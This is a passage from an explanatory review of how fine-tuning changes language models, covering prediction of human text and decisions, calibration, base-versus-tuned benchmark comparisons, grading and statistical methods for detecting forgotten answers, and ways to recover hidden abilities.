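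Real training doesn't reach this optimum, because all questions share the same weights and the reward is often an imperfect guide to the truth. The example proves that the loss can rise without any ability disappearing, but finding out whether this happens in real models requires measurement.

### How tuned models predict human writing

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared the base models Llama 2 and OLMo with versions that developers had tuned on human preferences. It tested how well the models predicted nine collections of text, which were of four kinds: typical pretraining material, such as Wikipedia and general web pages; news stories and research papers that appeared after the models did; instructions with model answers; and conversations with chat assistants. The tuned models generally predicted the text worse, even the assistant conversations, where one would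 expect tuning to help.

Li and colleagues tested whether the tuned models could still predict text and had only stopped doing so by default. They trained both the base and the tuned models further on text from each collection, and the tuned models still predicted it less well. They don't claim that this settles the question, only that the ability isn't trivial to recover. The comparison is demanding because the extra training also helps the base models, so a tuned model could recover its base model's original performance and still do worse than the further-trained base model.

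Unlike in the 60 percent example, training also changed the order of the answers in Llama 2. Li and colleagues gave the models story passages with the last word missing and counted how many wrong words each model ranked above the right one. This count depends only on the ranking, so overconfidence alone can't make a model's score worse. On average, the base model with 7 billion parameters ranked 7.6 wrong words above the right one, and its chat version ranked 10.0. For the models with 70 billion parameters, the figures were 6.2 and 8.6.

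The models did lose some ability to predict text after fine-tuning, although the larger model's first choice of word was hardly affected. The share of passages on which the first choice was exactly right fell from 68 to 57 percent in the smaller model and from 67.6 to 66.5 percent in the larger one.

Li and colleagues think the cause is what writing a long answer requires. A base model picks one plausible token after another, and one odd choice can spoil the rest of the text because the model continues from whatever it has already written. An assistant that has to finish a page of coherent advice does better if it keeps to text where it can predict what it will write next.

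Li and colleagues looked for signs of this by sampling 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and lining the answers up with software that biologists use to compare genetic sequences. The tuned models' answers contained long stretches of identical wording in the same order, with freer text in between. The researchers call these stretches anchor spans and compare them to the bullet points of an outline. On average, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in 60 of the 100 answers. The base models' answers had no such outline, even when the researchers adjusted the sampling so that both kinds of model used equally varied phrases overall.

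The models' probabilities fit this account. When a tuned model continues its own writing, its most likely next token has an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 when a base model continues its own. On human writing, however, tuned models spread their probability over slightly more tokens than base models do.

Li and colleagues suspect that the trade-off is fundamental, because acting requires a model to reduce the uncertainty about what it will write next, while predicting human text requires it to preserve all the uncertainty in that text. This argument is less convincing than their measurements, since in principle one model could do both, using the context to tell whether it is continuing a stranger's blog post or writing its own answer. They object that prompts rarely contain enough information to tell, and that a model of fixed size has to give up some of one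 skill for the other. They may be right, but experiments on two old families of base models can't establish this.

### Predicting what people decide

More people want to predict how customers, voters or negotiators will behave than how a web page continues, and some social scientists already use language models as stand-ins for human subjects. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested how well models predict human behavior, using 120 pairs that each matched a base model with a tuned version from the same developer.

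The test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in games lasting several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money that loses value every round. In the persuasion game, a seller who profits from every sale tells a buyer whether today's product is good, and the buyer learns over 20 rounds how much to trust the seller. Each model read the rules and the history up to one of these decisions, and the experimenters recorded the probabilities it gave to the possible choices, such as accepting or rejecting an offer. They then correlated these probabilities with what the players did, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

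They also ran the test on choices with no history. In some, people played a game once, with two options for each player, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In others, people chose between two lotteries.

| Decisions to predict | Base model won | Tuned model won |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Two-option games, repeated for 10 rounds | 81 | 13 |
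| Two-option games, played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Across the four kinds of repeated game, base models won 213 of 235 comparisons with tuned models. The experimenters excluded a pair when either model put too little probability on the permitted choices or when both predicted badly. In games played once, tuned models won by about four to one.

The prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models won about five to one whether both models in a pair received plain text or the tuned model's chat template. Asking the models to predict what a human would do made no difference either, with base models winning 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

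Shapira and colleagues attribute the pattern to the difference between how people ought to act and how they do act. The standard recommendation in game theory for games like these is the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. People follow it fairly well when they play a game once, and the tuned models' predictions were closer to it than the base models' were. After several rounds with the same opponent, people start to retaliate, return favours and hold grudges. Human raters don't reward a model for behaving this way, so training makes such behaviour less probable in the model's output. The round-by-round results support this explanation. In the bargaining game, tuned models won 61 to 32 on first-round decisions and lost 82 to 4 from the second round on.

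They also argue that the tuned models still have the relevant knowledge, because forgetting would have made them worse at everything. That doesn't follow, because forgetting can be selective, and the ability to follow a long history of play may be one of the things it damages. No prompt wording closed the gap, which is weak evidence against the idea that the models still have the ability and only need the right prompt. Retraining the tuned models on a few games would be a better test, but the experiments didn't include this.

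The effect is also less uniform than the counts of wins suggest. In bargaining, the typical gap in correlation ranged from 0.22 among the smallest models to 0.36 among the largest. In the repeated two-option games, it was only 0.04 to 0.11. A single family of models, Qwen, accounted for 97 of the 235 comparisons.

A benchmark of population statistics suggests the opposite. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) compared models' probabilities with large American surveys. One task asks how likely a person of a given age, sex and income is to have diabetes. Across 94 such tasks, the tuned model did at least as well as its base model in all five pairs. Plečko and colleagues cautiously describe this as no substantial change overall, with gains on some tasks and losses on others.

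This result is only weak evidence against the one from the games, because all the models did badly. A score of 0 means no better than a crude guess, and 100 means as good as the survey itself. The best open model averaged 17 when the experimenters read the probabilities off its answers, and 33 when they asked it for a probability. On a subset of the tasks, a program that gave everyone the national average would have scored 46. The scale also stops at zero, so a tuned model couldn't score lower than a base model already at zero. Fine-tuning can't destroy knowledge that the base model never had, and the base models clearly had some knowledge of the games.

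### Knowing how sure to be

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that when it gives answers a 70 percent probability, about 70 percent of them are right. Researchers usually measure calibration error by sorting answers into groups by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

Base models tend to be well calibrated because of the pretraining loss. Suppose a base model assigned 70 percent probability to its answers on a group of questions but got only 60 percent of them right. Lowering its confidence on that group would reduce the loss, and the model should already have learned such a simple adjustment during pretraining. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when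 no such adjustment could lower its loss. They assume without proof that pretraining gets a model close to that state.

Nothing similar keeps a model's confidence accurate during reward training. Suppose 100 questions look equally hard to the model. It gives its top answer to each a probability of 60 percent, and the top answers are right 60 times. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.6 for the top answers and 0.4 for the alternatives. By the formula for the optimum, with $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the top answer's odds by $e^{0.2/0.1}$, which raises its probability from 60 to 92 percent. The top answers are still right only 60 times out of 100, so the new probability is badly misleading, although a randomly sampled answer is now right 58 percent of the time instead of 52.

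*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the best-known real case, as evidence that instruction tuning and preference training damage calibration even when accuracy improves. The paper also blames benchmarks. Most give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a developer who trains for a high score teaches the model to guess.

Recent open models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With both versions prompted in plain text, tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points, but it also raised calibration error by 13.1 points, from about 6 to 19. The increase in calibration error varied widely between models. It rose from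 5.7 to 8.0 points in the largest Llama model and from 6.2 to 38.4 in the smallest Gemma model, although both models answered more questions correctly after tuning.

The chat template added another 2.7 points of error, so most of the change is in the weights. But part of the overconfidence depends on who seems to have given the answer. The tuned models were much more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared in the user's message. When the experimenters asked whether the answer was true, the difference in confidence averaged 16 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. This narrows the gap between the tuned and base models without retraining.

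On a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token. Answers to open questions can be worded differently but mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many of the tuned models were overconfident.

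The kind of tuning seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one line, starting with the base model Mistral-7B. The version trained only to imitate good answers stayed fairly well calibrated. A further version, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much less well calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because imitation uses the same penalty as pretraining and preference training doesn't. But this comparison covers only one line of models, and the theory predicts calibration only on questions like those in the training data.

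Base models also lose calibration on mathematics problems when they reason step by step, but they err in the opposite direction from fine-tuned models. On school-level problems, the most common of the 50 answers was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the total, so the model looked underconfident. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) studied models that handle images as well as text and found that, after fine-tuning, calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened.

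Lost calibration is sometimes easy to repair. In the example with 100 questions, anyone who checks the model's record will find that its answers are right 60 percent of the time when it reports 92 percent confidence, and can correct the figure. This correction doesn't help if the model becomes equally confident in every answer, because its confidence then can't be used to tell good answers from bad ones. That is a much more serious loss, but the calibration error doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

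### How far the loss tracks ability

There is strong evidence that pretraining loss is closely related to ability, at least among base models. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of different sizes on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text, then tested them on 12 tasks, from trivia to school mathematics. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On trivia questions, models with lower loss almost always scored higher, with a correlation of −0.996. On four harder tasks, including MMLU, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved steadily.

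Training on text prediction also affects what finished models do well, because their performance still depends on how probable the text is, even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. In 2023 Tom McCoy and colleagues reported that GPT-4 was much better at decoding a simple cipher when the hidden message was a likely sentence than when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same in both cases.

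The curve that Du and colleagues drew doesn't predict how a fine-tuned model with a higher loss will perform on tasks. They kept the text, tokens and network design the same, and the loss fell because the models learned more. In a fine-tuned model, the loss can rise because the model has been trained to produce something other than average text, a case their experiments don't cover. In all six pairs that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested, the fine-tuned model was more accurate than its base version on MMLU, one of the tasks on which Du and colleagues saw loss matter most. Those fine-tuned models very likely predict ordinary text worse than their base versions, as earlier fine-tuned Llama models did, though the experiment didn't measure this.

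The average loss over all tokens is also a poor way to detect whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 of the training text is the answer to a sum, and fine-tuning destroys the model's arithmetic, raising its loss on those tokens from 0.1 to 2.3 nats. The overall loss would rise by only 0.00022 nats, too little to notice. A small change of style that affects every sentence could raise the loss hundreds of times as much without harming any ability.

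Humans are the strongest counterexample to the idea that predicting text well is the same as being capable. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues had humans compete with language models at guessing the next token of ordinary web text, and the humans did worse than even quite small models that could barely hold a conversation. If text prediction were the measure of general competence, those models would rank above humans.

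### When worse prediction is a real loss

For most users, such as a buyer who wants contracts summarised, a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning does not count as a drop in capability. It is at most a reason for them to run more tests on their own tasks.

Worse prediction of human text can matter to anyone who uses the model to simulate people. A company that wants to rehearse a negotiation, or a sociologist who wants to simulate how neighbours fall out, needs the bluffing and spite that reward training suppresses. A tuned model may instead simulate how people would behave if they were fair and sensible, and the error is hard to spot because the results look reasonable. The evidence from the games favours base models for decisions that depend on a long history and tuned models for one-off choices, so even for simulating people, a higher loss on human text isn't enough to determine which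 model to use.

The loss is also real wherever someone relies on the model's probabilities. Suppose a clinic uses a model to sort test results and sends a case to a doctor only when the model's probability for its answer is below 90 percent. If the model gives its answers a 92 percent probability but only 60 percent of them are right, 40 of every 100 cases that skip the doctor are sorted wrongly, even though the model may have the same medical knowledge as before. Text compression also depends on the probabilities. A program can use a model to store a passage in roughly as many bits as the model's total prediction loss on it, so a higher loss means a larger file.

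Li and colleagues suggest a system that combines the two, using the tuned model to act and the base model to predict. This requires access to the base model, which companies that sell only a finished chatbot often don't provide.

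## How to compare a model before and after fine-tuning

To find out what fine-tuning did to a model, a developer runs the original and the tuned version on the same questions. Only the weights should differ between the two runs, but this is hard to arrange because a prompt that suits one model often hinders the other. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) found that base models beat their tuned versions at school mathematics by up to 33 percentage points. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) found that tuning helps most in mathematics. Much of this disagreement comes from how each team ran its tests.

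### The procedure

1. Write down the task and the scoring rule before running either model. Someone who picks the rule after seeing the answers can easily end up with the one that shows the loss they expected.
2. Test each model in the format that suits it best, as Harding and Sharadin recommend, and also test both in one shared format, which shows what a user who never changes the prompt would notice. Choose the formats on practice questions, with equal effort for each model.
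3. Allow both models the same number of attempts and the same maximum length of reasoning.
4. Read a sample of the answers that the program marked wrong, from both models, and check that it read them correctly.
5. Count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers.
6. Run the original model twice and count how many answers change. Fine-tuning has to change more than that before it can take the blame.

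Tests of truthfulness and safety are an exception to the advice about formats, because solved examples in these tests show a base model how to behave as well as how to lay out its answer. Harmon and colleagues therefore ran such tests only on pairs in which both models had already been instruction-tuned.

Counting refusals separately from wrong answers matters because fine-tuning changes a model's habits as well as its knowledge. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) compared models of up to 80 billion parameters across several kinds of fine-tuning, and found large shifts in robustness and default behaviour. Instruction tuning caused the largest shifts, while preference training caused smaller ones and sometimes recovered part of what a model had lost. Suppose a model's chemistry score falls from 80 to 70 because it now refuses ten questions about solvents. It may know as much chemistry as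 before, but you couldn't tell that from the total score.

### Base models ahead at school mathematics

Munjal and colleagues tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school-level word problems, with either no solved examples or eight in the prompt. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts reached the right answer. The table gives five of the eight pairs.

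| Percent of problems solved | Base, no examples | Tuned, no examples | Base, 8 examples | Tuned, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 86.50 | 84.84 | 83.25 | 85.82 |
| Llama3-3B | 56.71 | 61.86 | 73.92 | 81.27 |
| Qwen3-14B | 97.72 | 67.02 | 96.21 | 97.42 |
| Llama3-70B | 90.82 | 58.15 | 95.37 | 91.51 |
| Kimi-K2 | 98.86 | 67.63 | 97.88 | 95.83 |

Without examples, the base model scored higher than the fine-tuned model in seven of the eight pairs, by 32.67 points for Llama3-70B. With eight examples, the base model scored higher in four pairs and the fine-tuned model in the other four, and the largest lead for a base model was 3.86 points.

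Munjal and colleagues suggest that tuned models depend more on particular prompting patterns than on their own reasoning, but the scores suggest that something in the test got in the way of the larger models' answers. Without examples in the prompt, the tuned Qwen3-0.6B solved 85 percent of the problems, while Kimi-K2, which has about a trillion parameters, solved 68 percent. Kimi-K2 is unlikely to be worse at school arithmetic than a model more than a thousand times smaller.

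One possible cause is the output format. The tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in JSON, a data format with strict rules about brackets and quotation marks, and a program repaired broken output. The base models could write freely, and a small language model then picked out their final answers. Without a count of the answers that failed on format, this is only a guess, but eight examples of the expected layout closed most of the gap, as they would if format were the problem.

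The comparison was also unequal because the two models in each pair generated their 20 attempts differently. For the base models, the experimenters started each attempt with a different first token and then took the most likely token at every later step, which produces 20 different lines of reasoning. The tuned models had no forced variety and ran at a temperature of 0.05, which makes a token that was twice as likely as its rival about a million times as likely. Their 20 attempts must have been nearly identical. Munjal and colleagues acknowledge that they left using the same sampling method for both kinds of model to future work.

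This favours base models most when varied guesses are likely to include the right answer. The team's medical test, MedCalc, consists of calculations such as a drug dose or a patient's risk score. With no examples, base models did better overall in six of eight pairs. For Kimi-K2, the base model led by 28 points on diagnosis and 16 on severity, but trailed by 11 on laboratory values. Clinical risk and severity scores are often small whole numbers, and if ten values are plausible, 20 random guesses include the right one 88 percent of the time.

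Adding one solved example to the prompt didn't close the gap on MedCalc, where base models then outscored their tuned counterparts in seven of eight pairs. The tuned models' scores also depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Adding "Let's think step-by-step" raised the tuned Kimi-K2's score from 38 to 70 percent.

The MedCalc scores for base models need checking before anyone relies on them. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM and Llama base models have identical scores, to two decimals, in six of the seven categories. The smallest Qwen base model with one example has the same scores as the 8-billion-parameter Qwen base model without examples in all seven. Different models don't get scores this similar, so somebody probably copied a row into the wrong place.

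Munjal and colleagues also used Math-Perturb Hard, a set of 279 mathematics problems that look like familiar ones but need a different method. The tuned Llama3-70B scored 59.8 percent on Math-500, a standard set of harder mathematics problems, but 22.2 percent on Math-Perturb Hard. Kimi-K2's score fell from 94.2 to 76.3 percent. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign that tuned models rely on memorised solutions. That may be right, but the paper lists scores only for tuned models. Attributing the drops to tuning would also require evidence that the base models' scores fall less.

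### How the marking changes the result

The size of the fall on Math-Perturb Hard also depends partly on the grader. Munjal and colleagues marked answers to Math-500 and its altered version with two automatic graders, a standard one and a program called Math-Verify. The tuned Qwen3-14B's score fell by 38 points with the standard grader and by 16 with Math-Verify.

The choice of grader also affected comparisons between base and tuned models. On Math-500, the tuned Qwen3-14B scored 10.8 points below its base version with the standard grader, but only 0.8 points below with Math-Verify. The tuned Qwen3-8B scored 12.4 points below its base version with the standard grader and tied it exactly with Math-Verify. For Kimi-K2, which version scored higher depended on the grader, though the gap was only 0.4 points either way.

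The team read some of the answers and found that both programs had made mistakes. Math-Verify rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model had used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders rejected a plain "C" because the answer key had the letter in brackets. As with the formatting marks around GPT-4's code, strict grading can show a loss when only the notation has changed.

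Harmon and colleagues had similar trouble with models trained for programming. These models sometimes assigned the correct answer to a variable and printed it in a line of code, so a simple search for "Answer: B" missed it. The team gave the question, the response and the correct answer to another language model, which extracted the final choice. This corrected a few outliers but didn't change the general trends.

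### Why the other test found gains

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 pairs of models on about 100 tests or parts of tests. On mathematics problems with written answers, including competition problems, instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B changed 18.7 percent of all answers from wrong to right and 2.6 percent from right to wrong. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama base model trained on worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, the corresponding figures were 49.2 percent and 0.6 percent.

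The set-up differed from that of Munjal and colleagues in most important ways. Base and tuned models both answered at temperature 0.6 and, in almost every case, could write up to 32,768 tokens. Models were scored on a single answer, averaged over at least three runs, so a base model got no credit for being right once in 20 tries. Base models saw a few solved examples, while tuned models received instructions without examples and only had to end with a line such as "Answer: B". Some tuned models had also had long training in reasoning. The competition problems left far more room for improvement than GSM8K, on which several base models already scored above 95 percent.

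This set-up has its own bias, because the base models had to answer the multiple-choice test MMLU at once, while the tuned models reasoned step by step. MMLU supplies seven of the nine parts of the multiple-choice mathematics group, so some of the gain there must come from the chance to reason. A base model can also reason step by step when the examples show it how. Problems that require a written answer are probably a fairer test, and the gains on them are large.

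So each team gave an advantage to the side that won. Harmon and colleagues' results are more relevant for someone who asks a question once and reads the reply. Munjal and colleagues' results are closer to a measure of how well a base model can perform with a patient experimenter, but they don't show that the tuned model couldn't do as well.

Harmon and colleagues tried a shared format. When they gave base models the chat layout without examples, the Qwen models further trained on code appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Such a model might answer a question about who was president of the United States and then continue with code, which prevented the marking program from finding the answer. Adding a few examples to the prompt removed most of this apparent forgetting.

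### Counting the answers that change

A model's average score can stay the same while many of its answers change. If it forgets a fact about one president and learns a fact about another, its score doesn't change, but a user who asks about the first president is worse off. Harmon and colleagues therefore compare the model before and after fine-tuning question by question. A change from right to wrong, which they call "forgetting", and a change from wrong to right, which they call "backward transfer", are both item flips.

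On a multiple-choice test, some flips come from guessing. To estimate how many, the team assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. With four options, three random picks in four are wrong, so every three wrong answers imply one lucky right answer. If $a$ is the share of right answers, the share that is right by luck is

$$\frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

A right answer becomes wrong by chance if the original model guessed luckily and the tuned model then got the question wrong. If the two guesses are independent, the expected share of such questions is

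$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

The team subtracts this from the observed share of lost answers and counts a negative result as zero. The correction for gained answers is the same number, so the difference between the two shares doesn't change unless a result is cut off at zero.

The paper's example doesn't match this formula. In it, accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80 to 70 percent, and the paper gives the adjusted forgetting as about 6 percent. The formula gives $0.2/3 \times 0.3$, or 2 percent, as the forgetting expected by chance. Since accuracy fell by 10 points, at least 10 percent of answers must have changed from right to wrong. Subtracting chance leaves 8 percent if no answers changed from wrong to right, and more if some did. The error doesn't affect the paper's tables if the team used the formula to compute them.

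Suppose a developer tests a model on 1,000 four-option questions. It gets 80 percent right before fine-tuning and 78 percent after, having lost 90 right answers and gained 70. Chance accounts for

$$\frac{0.20}{3}\times 0.22 = 0.0147$$

or about 1.5 percent of the questions in each direction. That leaves 7.5 percent forgotten and 5.5 percent gained. On these assumptions, fine-tuning changed what the model knew on about 130 of the 1,000 questions, although the average moved by only 2 points.

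### Whether a fall is more than noise

The same developer may also want to know whether the 2-point fall would reappear on other questions of the same kind. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, uses only the answers that changed. If the two models are equally good on average, each of the 160 changed answers is as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the test computes

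$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-70)^2}{160} = 2.5$$

By convention, a result above 3.84 is statistically significant, because equally good models would produce one that large only 5 percent of the time. The value of 2.5 is below that threshold, and equally good models would produce a gap at least this large about 11 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that the models are equally good, because the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 4.5 points to a gain of about half a point. With the same proportions on 1,600 questions, the result would be 4.0, just above the threshold.

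Because both models answered the same questions, the developer can compare their scores question by question, which here reduces the standard error of the change. The standard error measures how far the change would typically vary from one set of questions to another. It is 1.3 points with this pairing, and would be 1.8 if the developer compared only the two averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends question-by-question comparison for this reason, along with reporting the standard error of the difference beside the scores.

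A developer who runs many tests needs a stricter threshold for statistical significance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about five in 100 tests will show a significant difference by chance even if performance has not changed.

McNemar's test concerns the net change, not whether the model really forgot the 7.5 percent. The chance correction can't show this either, because models often only partly know an answer. Suppose a model has a 60 percent chance of answering each question on a four-option test correctly. If it takes the test twice, 24 percent of the answers go from right to wrong and another 24 percent go from wrong to right. The formula puts chance flips from right to wrong at only 5.3 percent, so the model would seem to have forgotten almost 19 percent of the answers even though its weights didn't change.

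For this reason, the comparison needs a second run of the original model. If the developer in the example sees 75 losses and 75 gains between the two original runs, the 90 losses after fine-tuning are unremarkable. If there are only 15 of each, fine-tuning has changed many answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) makes this kind of check by comparing two samples from one model, where any difference must be noise. According to *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for analysing test results, a model can differ from itself by more than the published gap between two different models.

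Repeated runs reduce the noise as well as measuring it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems. In a paired comparison, the standard error is about 4 points with one answer per problem, and averaging over repeated answers reduces it to 1 or 2. But ten answers to each problem are still evidence about only 164 problems, and a calculation that treats them as 1,640 separate problems will make the result look more certain than it is. *evalci* cites work by Miller in which the correct standard errors were more than three times as large as those people usually report.

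### Losses by stage, subject and size

Harmon and colleagues report the following totals after correcting for guessing. These totals seem to exclude the mathematics problems with written answers, since QwQ-32B gained 54.8 percent on those problems but only 10.3 percent in total.

| Training | Model | Answers lost, percent | Answers gained, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
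| More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 |
| Reasoning, from a base model | QwQ-32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning, from a tuned model, little data | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| Reasoning, from a tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
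| Reasoning, from a tuned model, much data | OpenThinker3 7B | 8.4 | 9.7 |
| Reasoning about code, much data | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

One scale classes forgetting as low below 10 percent, moderate from 10 to 20 percent, and high above 20 percent. Most of the losses are low by this scale, and most instruction-tuned and reasoning models gained more than they lost. Models given more pretraining on a specialist subject tended to show a slight net loss.

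The tables never compare a model with itself, so it is hard to tell how much of this is noise. A useful substitute is the comparison between INTELLECT-2 and QwQ-32B, the model it was trained from. The two behave so similarly that Harmon and colleagues suspect the further training changed little. INTELLECT-2 lost 1.3 percent of the answers and gained 1.4 percent, so the noise left after the correction is probably no more than that for a strong model of this size. The noise could be considerably larger in the 7-billion-parameter rows, because a weaker model has low confidence in more of its answers.

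Harmon and colleagues counted the flips again using only questions on which two runs of the original model agreed and two runs of the tuned model agreed. The results were close to the corrected figures, which is some reassurance. This filter cuts false losses from 9 percent to about 1 on questions that a model gets right nine times in ten, but only from 24 percent to 21 on questions that it gets right six times in ten.

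Since noise produces as many gains as losses when a model hasn't changed, a large surplus in one direction is better evidence of a real change. All nine instruction-tuned models gained more than they lost in multiple-choice mathematics, with gains of 14 to 22 percent and losses of 4 to 9 percent. In the group labelled culture, all nine lost more than they gained, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 25.3 percent and gained 3.9. In history, law and the other liberal arts, Qwen2.5-7B's losses and gains were nearly equal, at 6.6 and 5.7 percent.

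The "culture" group is narrower than its name suggests, since it consists of two tasks, judging statements about sport and recommending films. The "knowledge" group includes counting objects and answering questions about short stories. The team also grouped tests partly because they showed similar patterns of forgetting, so some of the contrast between groups comes from the sorting. These results are too weak to conclude that instruction tuning makes models forget culture.

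Larger models usually lost less. After instruction tuning, the Qwen2.5-Coder models lost 13.0 percent of answers at 3 billion parameters and 8.4 percent at 32 billion. Noise could explain part of this difference, since larger models assign higher probability to their answers. But the gap between losses and gains also shrank, from 5.6 points to 0.8, which noise doesn't explain.

The breadth of the training data seems to matter more than the method. Harmon and colleagues found that reasoning models trained only on code or mathematics forgot more than those trained on a mixture, but found no consistent difference between imitation and reinforcement learning. In the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, reinforcement learning did less damage than imitation. Both findings can be true, because Harmon and colleagues compared finished models that also differed in their data and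 starting points, and such a comparison could easily miss a modest effect of the training method.

OpenMath2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, had the worst result in the study, losing 28.8 percent of the answers and gaining 4.2 percent. Its starting model knew an estimated 54.5 percent of the answers after correction for guessing, so OpenMath2 lost more than half of them. The figures for the code-trained Nemotron model probably overstate what it forgot, because models of this kind often put their answers inside Python code and, when the options were numbers, gave the number instead of the letter. Harmon and colleagues warn that a lost answer may reflect a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and their counts can't distinguish that from real loss without an attempt to recover the answer.

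## How to tell a lost ability from a hidden one

When a fine-tuned model stops answering questions it used to get right, the knowledge may be gone, or it may still be in the weights but not show up on the usual test. Researchers find out which by trying to bring the ability back. An ability is hidden if it returns with too little help to have been taught afresh, and lost if it doesn't return within the effort allotted to recovering it. The help can range from rewording the prompt to editing the weights. Stronger help reveals more hidden abilities, but it also makes it harder to rule out that the help itself supplied the ability.

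### A different prompt

Rewording the prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if a new wording brings back the right answers without containing them, the ability was still in the weights.

In 2024 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed a reason why this might work. A model has to infer from the prompt which task it faces, and fine-tuning biases that inference towards the new task. They found that prompts far from the fine-tuning data brought the old performance back. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models*, considered the idea proven only for synthetic data and small transformers, and looked for the same thing in ordinary language tasks. They write the probability that instruction $i$ leads the model to a line of reasoning $r$ as

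$$P(r\mid i)=\sum_c P(r\mid c)\,P(c\mid i)$$

where $c$ runs over the model's abilities. Suppose a model reasons correctly 90 percent of the time when it uses the right ability and never otherwise. If fine-tuning lowers the chance that it uses that ability from 1 to 0.1, accuracy falls from 90 percent to 9, although the ability itself is as good as before.

One model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and later to sort questions from Yahoo by topic. When given a pair of sentences again, it answered with a topic, "Health and Wellness".

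Sun and colleagues trained four models, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, on several tasks in a row. They then supplied the opening of a correct explanation and let the model finish it. According to their own check, the first fifth of an explanation reveals nothing important about the answer. With that much help, the models of 7 and 13 billion parameters recovered part of their old performance. To recover fully on two tests of sentence pairs, the largest model needed 40 percent of the explanation and the smallest needed 80 percent, by which point the model may have been copying the answer from the hint.

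They therefore also took 100 questions per task that the model had answered correctly before and now got wrong, and changed the instruction without adding any information about the task. The model then answered more than 90 percent of them correctly again. Mistral-7B recovered 100 percent on one of the sentence-pair tests and 95 percent on judging whether two questions mean the same thing.

These figures are less decisive than they look, because the team chose a separate prompt for each question, and chose it to produce the right answer or the start of a right explanation. When a question has only two or three possible answers, this might get the right one out of a model that had never learned the task. It would help to know how often that happens, and to test a prompt chosen on practice questions, unchanged, on new ones.

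If every prompt fails, the ability may still be there, since nobody can try them all.

### A few solved examples

Solved examples placed before the question make it clearer which task the model faces and what an answer should look like. In tests by Harmon and colleagues, adding a few examples removed most of the apparent forgetting in models given extra training on code.

A model can often fail on format even when it knows the answer. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2 1B, a small open base model, on 422 facts. The model missed 54, but for 47 of those it already ranked the right answer above every other possible answer of that kind, and only a continuation that wasn't an answer ranked higher. Its score rose from 87 to about 93 percent after 25 to 30 steps of training on documents that covered unrelated facts and always gave the answer straight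 after the relation.

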